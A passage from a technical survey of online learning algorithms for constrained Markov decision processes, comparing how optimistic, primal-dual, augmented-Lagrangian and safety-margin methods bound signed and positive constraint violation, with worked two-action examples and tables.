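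In the long run the agent acts in about 62.5 percent of episodes, so $n \approx 0.625k$. If $\hat c$ is close to 0.8, the violation in episode $k$ is about $0.79\beta/\sqrt k$, and the total over $K$ episodes is about $1.6\beta\sqrt K$. This growth comes from the algorithm's behaviour, so a sharper proof could not remove it.

The table uses Efroni and colleagues' interval with $\delta = 0.05$ and sets $\hat c$ to 0.8 throughout. Sampling noise would typically move the totals by around 5 percent.

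| Planned episodes $K$ | $\beta$ | Initial episodes in which the agent always acts | Total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 291 | 220 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 342 | 846 | 0.085 |
| 1 million | 6.3 | 444 | 9,960 | 0.010 |

After 10,000 episodes, OptCMDP's total violation is 34 times the expected total for the agent that used its estimates unadjusted, and after a million episodes it is 40 times. Almost all of OptCMDP's violation therefore comes from the deliberate bias rather than bad luck. By violating the constraint, OptCMDP earns more reward than the best safe policy. Over 10,000 episodes it acts about 7,307 times, compared with 6,250 for the safe policy, so its reward regret is about −1,057.

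These totals would be higher if the agent also had to learn that waiting has zero cost. The published formula can produce negative cost estimates, so the agent would plan as if waiting restored some of its budget, and the total would rise to about $2.8\beta\sqrt K$. Cutting the estimate off at zero prevents this.

Large violations eventually stop. In the run planned for a million episodes, the violation stays above 0.1 for about 2,700 episodes and above 0.01 for about 250,000. In general, the number of episodes with violation above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$, a bound that *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also derives. This bound is much looser than the counts in this run, since a total violation of 9,960 would allow nearly 100,000 episodes above 0.1.

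Whether optimism produces square-root growth depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would always act and never violate the constraint. With a threshold of 0, in a run planned for 10,000 episodes, it would act about 48 times and then stop for good once the lowered cost became positive. Its total violation would be about 38 and would grow only with the logarithm in $\beta^2$. The square root appears at a threshold of 0.5 because the best safe policy must keep taking the risky action at exactly the right rate. Each error in the estimated cost shifts the agent's rate, and OptCMDP always shifts it upwards. If the agent added the interval width instead of subtracting it, the same calculation would give no violations.

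### Where such violations are tolerable

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, defend this kind of learning for problems in which rewards and risks are linear functions of the chosen action. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that could plausibly be safe. They count Efroni and colleagues' work as part of the same approach. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's total positive violation is $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. On a fixed problem, lost reward and the total amount by which violations exceed any fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ both grow only like $\log^2 T$.

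Their main example is a drug trial with a limit on how far a heart or liver score may fall. A fall slightly beyond the limit affects a patient almost the same way as one just inside it. The limit also applies to an average, so some patients suffer harmful side effects even when the treatment satisfies it. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), which studies constraints whose thresholds the agent must also estimate, likewise recommends optimistic thresholds when some risk is acceptable in exchange for faster learning. Its examples are tasks that need a lot of exploration and resource allocation with loose constraints.

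This is a fair defence of the small violations late in a run, but a weak defence of the early ones. In the example with 10,000 episodes, the agent begins by acting 342 times in a row, which in a trial would be the first 342 patients, and each time the violation is 0.3, the largest possible.

Bura and colleagues' experiments show the same trade-off. In one of them, a wireless station streams media to a device and tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but it may use its fast service in at most five of an episode's ten steps on average. In results averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP reduced its lost reward fastest of the algorithms tested, but it violated the constraint significantly, as measured by the positive total. Using the fast service always costs exactly 1, with no noise, but OptCMDP's formula still subtracts an interval width from that cost.

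### The price of the linear programme

OptCMDP solves a new linear programme before every episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, an occupancy measure has 20,000 entries. The larger set of variables $z$ has 2 million entries, and the programme has a similar number of constraints.

Efroni and colleagues' second optimistic algorithm, OptCMDP-bonus, avoids the larger variables. It plans with the average transition probabilities and makes up for their errors by lowering the costs further, by

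$$w^{c} + H\sum_{s'} w^{p}(s').$$

The factor $H$ appears because a wrong transition can change the remaining cost by at most about $H$. This leaves an ordinary CMDP, whose linear programme has on the order of $SAH$ variables and constraints. The two-action example has no transitions to learn, so the two algorithms behave essentially the same way there.

The $\sqrt K$ term in the violation bound is the same as OptCMDP's, but the constant term is larger, at $S^2H^4A(\mathcal N H + S)$. For the 100-state problem with 10 possible next states for each action, this expression is nearly 5 trillion, compared with about 9 million for OptCMDP, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. The increase comes from cost estimates that can fall far below zero. An episode's true cost lies between 0 and $H$, but its estimate can be as low as about $-\sqrt S H^2$, which is −4,000 here. In a problem without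 constraints, an algorithm could replace negative values with zero as it works backwards through the steps. Efroni and colleagues did not see how to do this in a linear programme over occupancy measures, and left the question open.

Even the smaller programme grows with the number of states, and they expected it to require too much computation to be practical for large problems. Müller and colleagues observe that most modern CMDP algorithms are primal-dual instead. They also warn that some primal-dual methods update occupancy measures directly, and that each such update takes at least as much computation as solving the linear programme.

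Updating policies directly takes less computation. With a fixed Lagrange multiplier as the weight on cost, the problem has no constraints, and the agent can find a best policy by working backwards from the last step, without a linear programme. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* later matched the $\sqrt K$ rate for the positive total without optimising over occupancy measures. But the right multiplier depends on the same unknown rewards, costs and transitions as the best policy, so the agent has to learn it while it acts.

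## Primal-dual algorithms: a price on cost that must first be learned

A Lagrange multiplier with the right value turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one by penalizing cost. If the multiplier starts at zero, the agent is not penalized for cost at first, so it breaks the constraint until the multiplier has risen far enough. These early violations count in both totals. The positive total can also grow later because, even when the multiplier is nearly right, the agent may keep switching between policies that are too risky and policies that are too cautious.

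### Finding the right price

For a policy $\pi$ and a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is the expected reward minus the price of any violation:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi)-\tau\bigr).$$

Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value any policy can reach at price $\lambda$. The best safe policy $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty, so $D(\lambda)$ is at least $V_r(\pi^*)$ at every price. Strong duality means that the two are equal at the best price. It holds for CMDPs because expected reward and expected cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Efroni and colleagues point out that the problem is therefore convex in the occupancy measure, although people often describe reinforcement learning as non-convex.

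In the two-action example, the best response switches from always acting to always waiting at a price of 1.25, so

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.3\lambda & \text{for } \lambda \le 1.25,\\ 0.5\lambda & \text{for } \lambda \ge 1.25.\end{cases}$$

The graph is a V whose lowest point is at $\lambda = 1.25$ and $D = 0.625$, the reward of the best safe policy. On each arm, the slope is the violation of the best response with its sign reversed: always acting violates by 0.3 and always waiting by −0.5. An agent can therefore move downhill by running the best response and adjusting the price by its violation $v_k$:

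$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\, v_k\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price reacts.

Efroni and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this update. OptDual-CMDP lowers the estimated costs as OptCMDP does, then finds the best policy for the current price by working backwards from the last step. At each state, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities within their intervals.

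OptPrimalDual-CMDP does even less work per episode. It only evaluates its current policy and shifts some probability towards the actions that look better:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\theta\, Q_k(s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the estimated reward minus $\lambda_k$ times the estimated cost, both counted from that point on, and $\theta$ is a second step size. The method can also replace negative cost estimates with zero as it works backwards, which OptCMDP-bonus could not do inside its linear programme.

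### The multiplier as a running total

Cutting the price off at zero can only raise it, so $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta v_k$. If we start from $\lambda_1 = 0$ and add up all $K$ episodes, the intermediate prices cancel and leave

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the multiplier is never cut off at zero, the two sides are equal, and the multiplier is the signed total violation times the step size. To raise the multiplier from 0 to its optimal value $\lambda^*$, the agent must then accumulate a signed violation of $\lambda^*/\eta$, which is $\lambda^*\sqrt K$ when $\eta = 1/\sqrt K$.

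A larger step size would reduce this amount, but it weakens the guarantee on reward. At price $\lambda_k$, the best response scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, so

$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; -\lambda_k v_k .$$

The agent can lose reward only in episodes where it stays below the threshold. Squaring the price update and adding up the episodes turns this into

$$\text{reward regret} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta H^2 K}{2}.$$

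The violation bound scales as $1/\eta$ and the reward bound as $\eta K$. A step size of order $1/\sqrt K$ makes both bounds of order $\sqrt K$, which is why this step size appears in the theorems.

These inequalities hold when the costs are known. OptDual-CMDP updates the price with estimated violations, which are too low because the algorithm is optimistic. Its true signed total is therefore at most $\lambda_{K+1}/\eta$ plus the sum of the estimation errors, which is of order $\sqrt K$. The theorems for both algorithms bound the signed total at order $\sqrt K$, with extra factors for the number of constraints and the scale of the price.

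### The example with best responses

Suppose the agent knows all the costs and rewards and runs the best response for 10,000 episodes with $\eta = 0.01$. Each episode of acting raises the price by 0.003, and each episode of waiting lowers it by 0.005. The agent acts in the first 417 episodes, which brings the price to 1.251. The agent then repeats a cycle of eight episodes, acting in five and waiting in three, and the price stays between 1.246 and 1.253.

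| | After 417 episodes | After 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes spent acting | 417 | 6,406 |
| Price $\lambda$ | 1.251 | 1.248 |
| Signed total violation | 125.1 | 124.8 |
| Positive total violation | 125.1 | 1,922 |

The signed total has stopped growing by episode 417, and the price is nearly perfect from then on. The positive total keeps growing at 1.5 per cycle, or 0.1875 per episode. More knowledge would not slow this growth, since the agent already knows everything.

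The step size affects the signed total but hardly affects the positive one. With $\eta = 1$, the price never exceeds 1.55, so the signed total stays below that limit too, however long the run. The agent still acts in about 62.5 percent of episodes and violates the constraint by 0.3 each time. The large step does not reduce the reward in this example, but in other problems wide swings in the price can reduce it by an amount proportional to $\eta K$.

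Learning the costs makes the start much slower. Suppose the agent uses OptCMDP's confidence intervals with $\delta = 0.05$, the average observed cost of acting is exactly 0.8, and the agent knows everything else. For the first 342 episodes, the lowered cost of acting is below the threshold of 0.5, so the price stays at zero. The price then rises slowly, and the agent first waits at about episode 1,670. After 10,000 episodes, the signed total is about 990 and the positive total about 2,250. OptCMDP's signed and positive totals were both 846 in the same setting, so most of the signed total here comes from optimism and the rest from learning the price.

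### Why switching between pure policies cannot work

The positive total in this example grows linearly under any rule for setting the price, as long as each episode's policy is either "always act" or "always wait". If the agent acts in $N$ of the $K$ episodes, its reward regret is $0.625K - N$ and its positive total is $0.3N$. Therefore

$$\text{positive total} = 0.1875\,K - 0.3 \times \text{reward regret}.$$

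If the reward regret is sublinear, the positive total must be at least about $0.19K$. The agent can avoid violations only by giving up reward in a fixed share of episodes.

OptDual-CMDP runs one of these two policies here, except possibly at an exact tie, because it works backwards and selects a single best action in each state. Its signed reward regret is sublinear by Efroni and colleagues' theorem, so its positive total is linear. They suspected that the weaker guarantee for their Lagrangian methods was not an artefact of the proof, and this example confirms that for OptDual-CMDP.

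Even at a price of exactly 1.25, where acting with probability 0.625 is a best response, nothing in the algorithm singles out that policy.

### Gradual policy updates swing too

OptPrimalDual-CMDP can run randomised policies, so the argument about pure policies does not apply to it. It can still fail in a similar way, because the policy and the price respond to each other and each reverses direction too late. While the price is below 1.25, the policy shifts towards acting, even if it already violates the constraint. While the policy violates the constraint, the price rises, even if it is already above 1.25.

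Suppose again that the agent knows all the costs and rewards. It starts with a 50% chance of acting and uses a step size of $1/\sqrt K$ for both updates. For large $K$, we can treat the two updates as a pair of differential equations whose solution is a closed loop. The price rises from 0 to 2.5 and falls back, while the probability of acting swings between about 0.98 and 0.11. One loop takes roughly $19.8\sqrt K$ episodes.

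With 10,000 episodes, one loop takes about 1,980 episodes. The agent is above the threshold for about 1,120 episodes in a row, then below it for the other 860. Each loop adds 250 to the positive total, which reaches about 1,250 by the end of the run, while the signed total stays between roughly 0 and 250. With a million episodes, the smaller steps make each loop ten times as long, but the swings are just as large, so the positive total is again about an eighth of the number of episodes.

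The price cap in OptPrimalDual-CMDP can also stop the algorithm from correcting violations. Efroni and colleagues set the cap at $\rho$, an upper bound on the optimal price that equals the reward gap to a strictly safe policy divided by that policy's slack. In the two-action example, every strictly safe policy gives $\rho = 1.25$, exactly the optimal price. At prices up to 1.25, acting never scores worse than waiting, so with known costs and rewards the probability of acting never falls. With the published step sizes, that probability climbs to about 0.92 and stays there. Every later episode then has a violation of about 0.23, so even the signed total grows linearly.

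The proof has the same weak point. It shows that reward regret plus $\rho$ times the signed total is small, then concludes that the signed total is small. But an agent that always acts gains 0.375 in reward per episode, which cancels the penalty of 1.25 times its violation of 0.3, so the sum is zero although the violation is large. The argument works if we replace $\rho$ by $2\rho$, since the extra reward can then offset at most half of the penalty. This changes only the constant in the theorem for OptDual-CMDP, which has no cap. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs a higher cap, though Efroni and colleagues remark that larger caps would also work.

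### The swings in experiments

Müller and colleagues tested both algorithms in the randomly generated CMDP described earlier. Independently drawn rewards and constraints would seldom conflict, so they made the constraint require enough of a second reward, which they set to one minus the ordinary reward, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes. They tried six settings for every algorithm and reported the setting that did best without cancellation.

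The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues did better on the signed totals, but worse on the positive totals, than the versions Müller and colleagues designed to stop the swings. A larger step size made the swings faster but did not change their height, as in the two-action example. These results support the conclusion about linear growth, though all the evidence comes from small random problems with a built-in conflict.

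*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* lists two earlier attempts to damp the swings, both with weaker guarantees. One borrows PID control from engineering, which reacts to the trend and history of an error as well as its current size. It worked in experiments with neural networks but has no proven guarantee. The other uses "optimistic" gradients, which anticipate the next update, but its theory covers only an idealised version in which the CMDP is fully known.

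### A quadratic penalty

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds* itself proposes OptAug-CMDP, which changes the problem that the agent solves at each price. Instead of charging in proportion to the violation, it uses the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool from optimisation. For known costs and a single constraint, the agent maximises

$$V_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\Bigl(\max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c(\pi)-\tau)\}\Bigr)^2$$

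and then updates the price as before. The penalty for each further unit of cost now rises with the violation, so the agent no longer jumps from one extreme to the other.

In the two-action example, the maximum lies where the updated price $\lambda_k + \eta v_k$ equals 1.25, provided the required probability of acting is at most 1. If the step is large enough, the agent therefore reaches the right price in a single episode. From then on, the formula gives $v_k = 0$, so the agent acts with probability 0.625. With $\eta = 1$, the agent always acts in the first four episodes, which brings the price to 1.2. In the fifth episode it exceeds the threshold by 0.05, and it never violates the constraint again. The signed and positive totals of the violation are both 1.25.

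The same rule still links the price to the signed total. But no episode now has a negative violation, so no violations cancel in the total, and the step size no longer has to shrink with $K$.

In an unknown CMDP, the estimated problem changes before every episode, and so does the right Lagrange multiplier. OptAug-CMDP handles this by increasing $\eta$ at the rate $k^{2.5}$, where $k$ counts the episodes after an initial phase. Its positive total is then of order $\sqrt K$, as it is for OptCMDP.

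This result requires the agent to know a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its slack in advance, and to run that policy for a while before it starts to explore. For a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, 10 possible next states and a slack of 1, the formula for the length of this phase gives about 6 billion episodes, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms, if the estimated model is to keep half of the slack. The agent violates no constraints during this phase, but it collects only the safe policy's reward.

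The other drawback is the amount of computation. Because of the squared penalty, the problem can't be solved with a linear programme or a single backward pass, so the algorithm approaches the solution through a series of ordinary planning problems. The number of these problems is proportional to $\eta_k$ divided by the permitted error. The error has to shrink like $1/\eta_k$, so the number of problems grows like $k^5$. By the hundredth episode after the initial phase, the factor $k^5$ is 10 billion. Müller and colleagues call the method efficient in the paper, but in later work they say that it lacks the efficiency they want.

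### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues' later algorithm keeps the cheap updates of OptPrimalDual-CMDP and adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,\lambda) = \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) + \mu\Bigl(\text{entropy}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Bigr).$$

The entropy of a policy measures how random it is. The policy is chosen to maximise the objective, so the entropy term favours randomised policies. The multiplier is chosen to minimise it, so the quadratic term pulls the multiplier towards zero. This regularisation gives the game between policy and multiplier a unique solution, and the iterates spiral inward instead of following a closed loop. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* introduced the scheme for a known CMDP with one constraint. Müller and colleagues extended it to several constraints and to learning, and simplified the policy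 update.

The solution of the regularised game is not the best safe policy. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives a violation of exactly $\mu\lambda$, so the agent settles slightly above the threshold. Reducing $\mu$ brings it closer but also weakens the damping, because the swings shrink by a factor of only about $1-\eta\mu$ per episode. In the two-action example with $\eta = 0.01$, the trade-off looks like this:

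| Strength $\mu$ | Violation at the settled policy | Episodes for the swings to shrink by 63 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | about 10,000 |

With $\mu = 0.1$, the settled policy alone would produce a positive total of about 1,100 over 10,000 episodes, only slightly less than the 1,250 without regularisation. With $\mu = 0.01$, the swings are still far from dying out when the run ends.

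The theorem balances these effects by setting $\mu = K^{-1/7}$ and making $\eta$ proportional to $K^{-5/7}$. It also lets the cap on the price grow like $K^{1/14}$, because with several constraints the violation bound contains the reciprocal of that cap. The early swings, the estimation errors, and the bias from the regularisation and the cap then each contribute a term of order $K^{13/14}$ to the positive total. Müller and colleagues round the exponent to 0.93. The bound on the average violation shrinks like $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

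For 4,000 episodes, the theorem prescribes a $\mu$ of about 0.31 and a step size of at most 0.0005. In their experiments, they used a $\mu$ of 0.01 or 0.02 and step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2, explaining that the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the theoretical values. So the experiments show that damping can work, but do not test the guarantee.

The user needs at least a rough idea of the slack of a strictly safe policy, because both the step size and the cap in the theorem contain it. The paper nevertheless describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

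Kitamura and colleagues' uniform-PAC algorithm, whose positive total is of order $K^{6/7}$, belongs to the same regularised family. Müller and colleagues mention another primal-dual method, by Ghosh and co-authors, that has a sublinear positive total but runs in exponential time.

### A penalty that switches on and off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* achieves $\sqrt K$ bounds without regularisation. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the price directly in each episode instead of learning it. After choosing a policy, it checks whether the policy's estimated cost exceeds the threshold. If so, the price for that episode is $(H+1)/\text{slack}$, and otherwise it is zero. The algorithm then uses this price to update the policy by a small step.

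In the two-action example, the high price is $2/0.5 = 4$. A policy that acts with probability $p$ scores

$$p - 4\max\{0,\ 0.8p-0.5\}.$$

| Probability of acting | Score at a fixed price of 1.25 | Score with the switching price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.2 |

The best safe policy is now the only one with the highest score. A policy that violates the constraint by $v$ gains at most $1.25v$ in reward and incurs a penalty of $4v$, so its score is at least $2.75v$ below the maximum. No policy scores above 0.625, so a good episode cannot offset a bad one. The positive total is therefore at most the total shortfall in score divided by 2.75.

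The remaining step is to keep that shortfall small even though the price jumps between 0 and 4. For this, CPD-PO uses PO-DB, an existing policy-optimisation method for unconstrained problems in which the losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. Its guarantee has the required $\sqrt K$ rate for any sequence of losses, including one that depends on the agent's earlier policies.

To compare this with the ordinary primal-dual updates, we use the same simple exponential policy update, step size of 0.01 and known costs. When the probability of acting rises above 0.625, the next update pushes it back below, so no violation exceeds about 0.002. After 10,000 episodes, the positive violations add up to about 3, compared with 1,250 for the ordinary updates. With a step size of $1/\sqrt K$, this total still grows like $\sqrt K$, reaching about 29 over a million episodes.

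Unusually, the theorem's bound on lost reward contains one over the slack, but its bound on violation does not. A small slack raises the price, which increases the possible shortfall and the penalty per unit of violation in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel in the violation bound. The user must supply the slack. An underestimate is safe because it only raises the penalty, but an overestimate may leave the penalty too weak to outweigh the reward from violations.

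Avoiding the linear programme also makes the bound looser. For one constraint, the leading term for the positive total is $H^3|X|\sqrt{AK}$, where $|X|$ counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. For a CMDP with $S$ states at each of $H$ steps, the term is $H^4S\sqrt{AK}$, which is $H^2$ times the corresponding term for OptCMDP, or 400 times with 20 steps. This gap may reflect the proof more than the algorithm's behaviour.

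### The growth that remains

The algorithms differ in which total they bound and in what the user has to know or compute:

| Algorithm | Total bounded | Growth | Needed in advance | Main work in episode $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | signed | $\sqrt K$ | upper bound on the price | one backward planning pass |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP, with a higher cap | signed | $\sqrt K$ | upper bound on the price | evaluating the current policy |
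| OptAug-CMDP | positive | $\sqrt K$ | a strictly safe policy and its slack | of order $k^5$ planning passes |
| Müller and colleagues' regularised method | positive | $K^{0.93}$ | the slack | evaluating the current policy |
| CPD-PO | positive | $\sqrt K$ | the slack | evaluating and updating the policy |

Knowing the slack does not stop total violation from growing, because these algorithms use the slack to scale the price but still target the threshold. They also all evaluate policies using estimates that make the constraint look easier to satisfy than it is.

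The analysis of OptAug-CMDP splits the violation into two parts. The first comes from solving the estimated problem only approximately. In the $k$-th episode after the initial phase, it is at most of order $k/k^{2.5} = k^{-1.5}$, so its total stays finite however many episodes are run. The second comes from the gap between estimated and true costs, and its bound grows like $\sqrt K$.

In the two-action example, a perfect primal-dual method would settle on the policy that OptCMDP chooses. Removing the swings would therefore reduce OptDual-CMDP's positive total after 10,000 episodes from about 2,250 to about 850. The remaining violation would keep growing like $\sqrt K$ as long as the agent plans with lowered costs and aims exactly at the threshold.

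## Bounded violation from a shrinking safety margin

Like the algorithms above, OptPess-PrimalDual, a primal-dual algorithm from Liu and colleagues, uses favourable cost estimates, but it targets a cost below the threshold by a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. This margin keeps the signed total violation below a bound that does not depend on the number of episodes. The positive total is harder to bound, because in that total a cautious episode cannot offset a risky one.

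### A lower target in each episode

In episode $k$, OptPess-PrimalDual works with a tightened constraint,

$$V_c(\pi) + \varepsilon_k \le \tau, \qquad \varepsilon_k = 5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\ln(k/\delta')+1}{\sqrt{k\,\ln(k/\delta')}},$$

where $\delta' = \delta/(16S^2AH)$. Apart from logarithms, the margin $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, the same rate as the error of an average.

Early on, the margin can exceed the slack of every policy, so that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint. This does not stop the algorithm, because the margin enters only through the Lagrange multiplier:

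1. Raise the estimated rewards and lower the estimated costs by their confidence widths, plus an allowance for errors in the transitions.
2. Find the best policy when each unit of cost has the price $\lambda_k/\eta_k$, with $\eta_k = \text{slack}\cdot H\sqrt k$. This takes one backward pass from the last step.
3. Update the multiplier to $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \hat C_k + \varepsilon_k - \tau\}$, where $\hat C_k$ is the lowered estimate of the policy's cost, cut off at zero.
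4. Run the policy and add the new data.

The margin increases the multiplier even when the estimated cost equals the threshold. The multiplier therefore responds sooner, and it settles only when the policies' average cost stays below the threshold.

### How the margins cancel the growth

As in the earlier primal-dual algorithms, the multiplier is at least the running total of its updates. Adding up the updates and replacing the estimated costs by the true ones gives

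$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_c(\pi_k) - \hat C_k\bigr)}_{\text{estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_{K+1}}_{\text{final multiplier}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k}_{\text{margins}} .$$

Without margins, the estimation error and the multiplier would both grow like $\sqrt K$. Liu and colleagues bound the three terms as follows, leaving out constants and terms that grow only like powers of $\ln K$:

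| Term | Bound |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | at most $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}$ |
| Final multiplier | at most $8H^2\sqrt K$ |
| Sum of the margins | at least $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}$ |

The formula for $\varepsilon_k$ comes from the last row. It is the derivative of $10H^2\sqrt{S^3Ak\ln(k/\delta')}$ with respect to $k$, so the margins add up to the amount the proof needs.

The bound on the multiplier uses the strictly safe policy. When the multiplier puts enough weight on cost, that policy would score better than any policy whose estimated cost is near the tightened threshold. The best response must therefore have a low estimated cost, so the multiplier falls by at least a quarter of the slack per episode. This decrease starts once the multiplier passes roughly $8H^2\sqrt k$, which corresponds to a weight on cost of $8H/\text{slack}$.

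After the margins cancel the estimation error, $2H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}$ of their total remains. This is enough to offset the multiplier if $S^3A\ln(K/\delta')$ is at least 16, which holds in any problem with two or more states and two or more actions. The remainder also grows faster than the logarithmic terms, so in a long enough run the bound becomes negative, which means the agent has been safer on average than the constraint required.

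What remains is a constant from the initial episodes. Let $k_0$ be the first episode from which the margin stays below half the slack. Its order is $H^4S^3A/\text{slack}^2$, times a logarithm that does not contain $K$. Before $k_0$, the proof has no strictly safe policy to pull the multiplier down, so it allows the largest possible increase in every episode. The ceiling on the signed total is then of order

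$$k_0H + H^2\sqrt{S^3A\,k_0\ln(k_0/\delta')} .$$

This ceiling applies at the end of the planned run. The confidence widths contain $\ln K$ from the first episode, but after $K'$ episodes the margins have reached only $\ln K'$. The printed constants guarantee the cancellation once $\ln(K'/\delta')$ is at least 64 percent of $\ln(K/\delta')$. The proof therefore allows the total violation to exceed the constant early in a very long run.

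### What the algorithm needs and what it loses

Liu and colleagues assume that a strictly safe policy exists and that the user knows its expected cost but not the policy itself. Such knowledge is unusual, but a hospital might know from published trials that some dosing rule keeps side effects at half the permitted level, even if it doesn't know the rule.

The algorithm uses this number only to scale the multiplier through $\eta_k$, so an upper bound on the safe policy's cost is enough. If the user overestimates the slack by a factor $f$, the bound on the multiplier grows by the same factor, but the surplus margins still cover it as long as $4f \le \sqrt{S^3A\ln(K/\delta')}$.

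The margin costs reward. To move a policy's expected cost down by $\varepsilon_k$, one can mix in a strictly safe policy with probability $\varepsilon_k/\text{slack}$, which loses at most $H\varepsilon_k/\text{slack}$ in reward. Summed over all episodes, this gives a reward regret of

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\frac{H^3}{\text{slack}}\sqrt{S^3AK}\Bigr)$$

plus a constant that contains $1/\text{slack}^2$. The order in $K$ is the same as without a margin, but the bound now doubles whenever the slack halves.

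Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes. A bound on total violation still allows many large violations at the start, when a new system may be least able to withstand them.

### The margin in the two-action example

The published margin is too large to be useful in this small example, so this calculation uses a margin of $5/\sqrt k$. The agent plans for 10,000 episodes and knows everything except the cost of acting. It uses OptCMDP's confidence intervals with $\delta = 0.05$, and its average observed cost of acting is exactly 0.8. The penalty per unit of cost is $\lambda_k/(0.5\sqrt k)$, as in OptPess-PrimalDual.

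| | No margin | Margin $5/\sqrt k$ |
|---|---|---|
| First episode in which the agent waits | about 740 | about 64 |
| Signed total after 10,000 episodes | 920 | −94 |
| Positive total after 10,000 episodes | 2,220 | 1,840 |
| Reward regret after 10,000 episodes | −1,150 | 118 |

For the first 99 episodes, the safety margin exceeds 0.5, the slack the agent would have if it only waited. The multiplier would therefore rise even if the agent never acted, which is why the agent changes its behavior so early. Its signed total violation peaks at about 19 and then falls below zero.

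A margin of exactly $5/\sqrt k$ would be too small for some runs. In a run planned for a million episodes, the confidence intervals are wider because their width depends on $\ln K$, and the signed total violation would end at about 590. The published margin includes a logarithm, which prevents this.

The safety margin hardly reduces the positive total, because it only makes episodes of acting slightly rarer. OptPess-PrimalDual plays best responses, so in each episode here its policy is either to always act or to always wait, and each episode of acting exceeds the threshold by 0.3 whatever the margin. As with OptDual-CMDP, sublinear reward regret therefore forces the positive total to grow linearly.

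### When the average policy is enough

Episodes below the threshold $\tau$ can offset episodes above it without harm if the only policy used afterward is a random mixture of the past policies, because the mixture's expected cost exceeds $\tau$ by at most the signed total violation divided by $K$. If the signed total against a tightened threshold $\tau - \kappa$ is at most $C\sqrt K$, a fixed margin of $\kappa = C/\sqrt K$ keeps the mixture's expected cost at or below $\tau$.

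The best-response agent with known costs and a step size of 0.01 reaches a signed total violation of about 125 after 10,000 episodes, so its mixture exceeds the threshold by about 0.0125. Lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.4875 brings the mixture's cost back to about 0.5, but the swings along the way are as large as before.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed margin of this kind. They study problems that run indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. Their algorithm uses a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to find a policy that satisfies the constraints and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. The zero-violation guarantee applies only to this final policy and does not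 count unsafe actions during training, since they harm nobody in a simulator.

Triple-Q, an algorithm by Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), learns without a simulator or estimates of transition probabilities. Its signed total violation is zero for large enough $K$, and its reward regret is of order $K^{4/5}$. The average loss of reward therefore shrinks like $K^{-1/5}$, so reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ samples, the figure Bai and colleagues list. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 100,000 samples, compared with 100 for a method that needs $1/\epsilon^2$.

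Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2025) combine a safety margin with Bayesian learning. According to *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, their algorithm has reward regret of order $\sqrt K$ and constant signed total violation, like OptPess-PrimalDual. The analysis of their algorithm also offsets the summed violations with the summed margins, so the result does not rule out alternating between risky and cautious policies.

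Being cautious about one part of the problem may not improve the rate. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, the agent must also estimate the threshold, and one version of the algorithm plans with the strictest threshold that the data allow. The proven bound on its signed total violation is still $\tilde O(\sqrt K)$.

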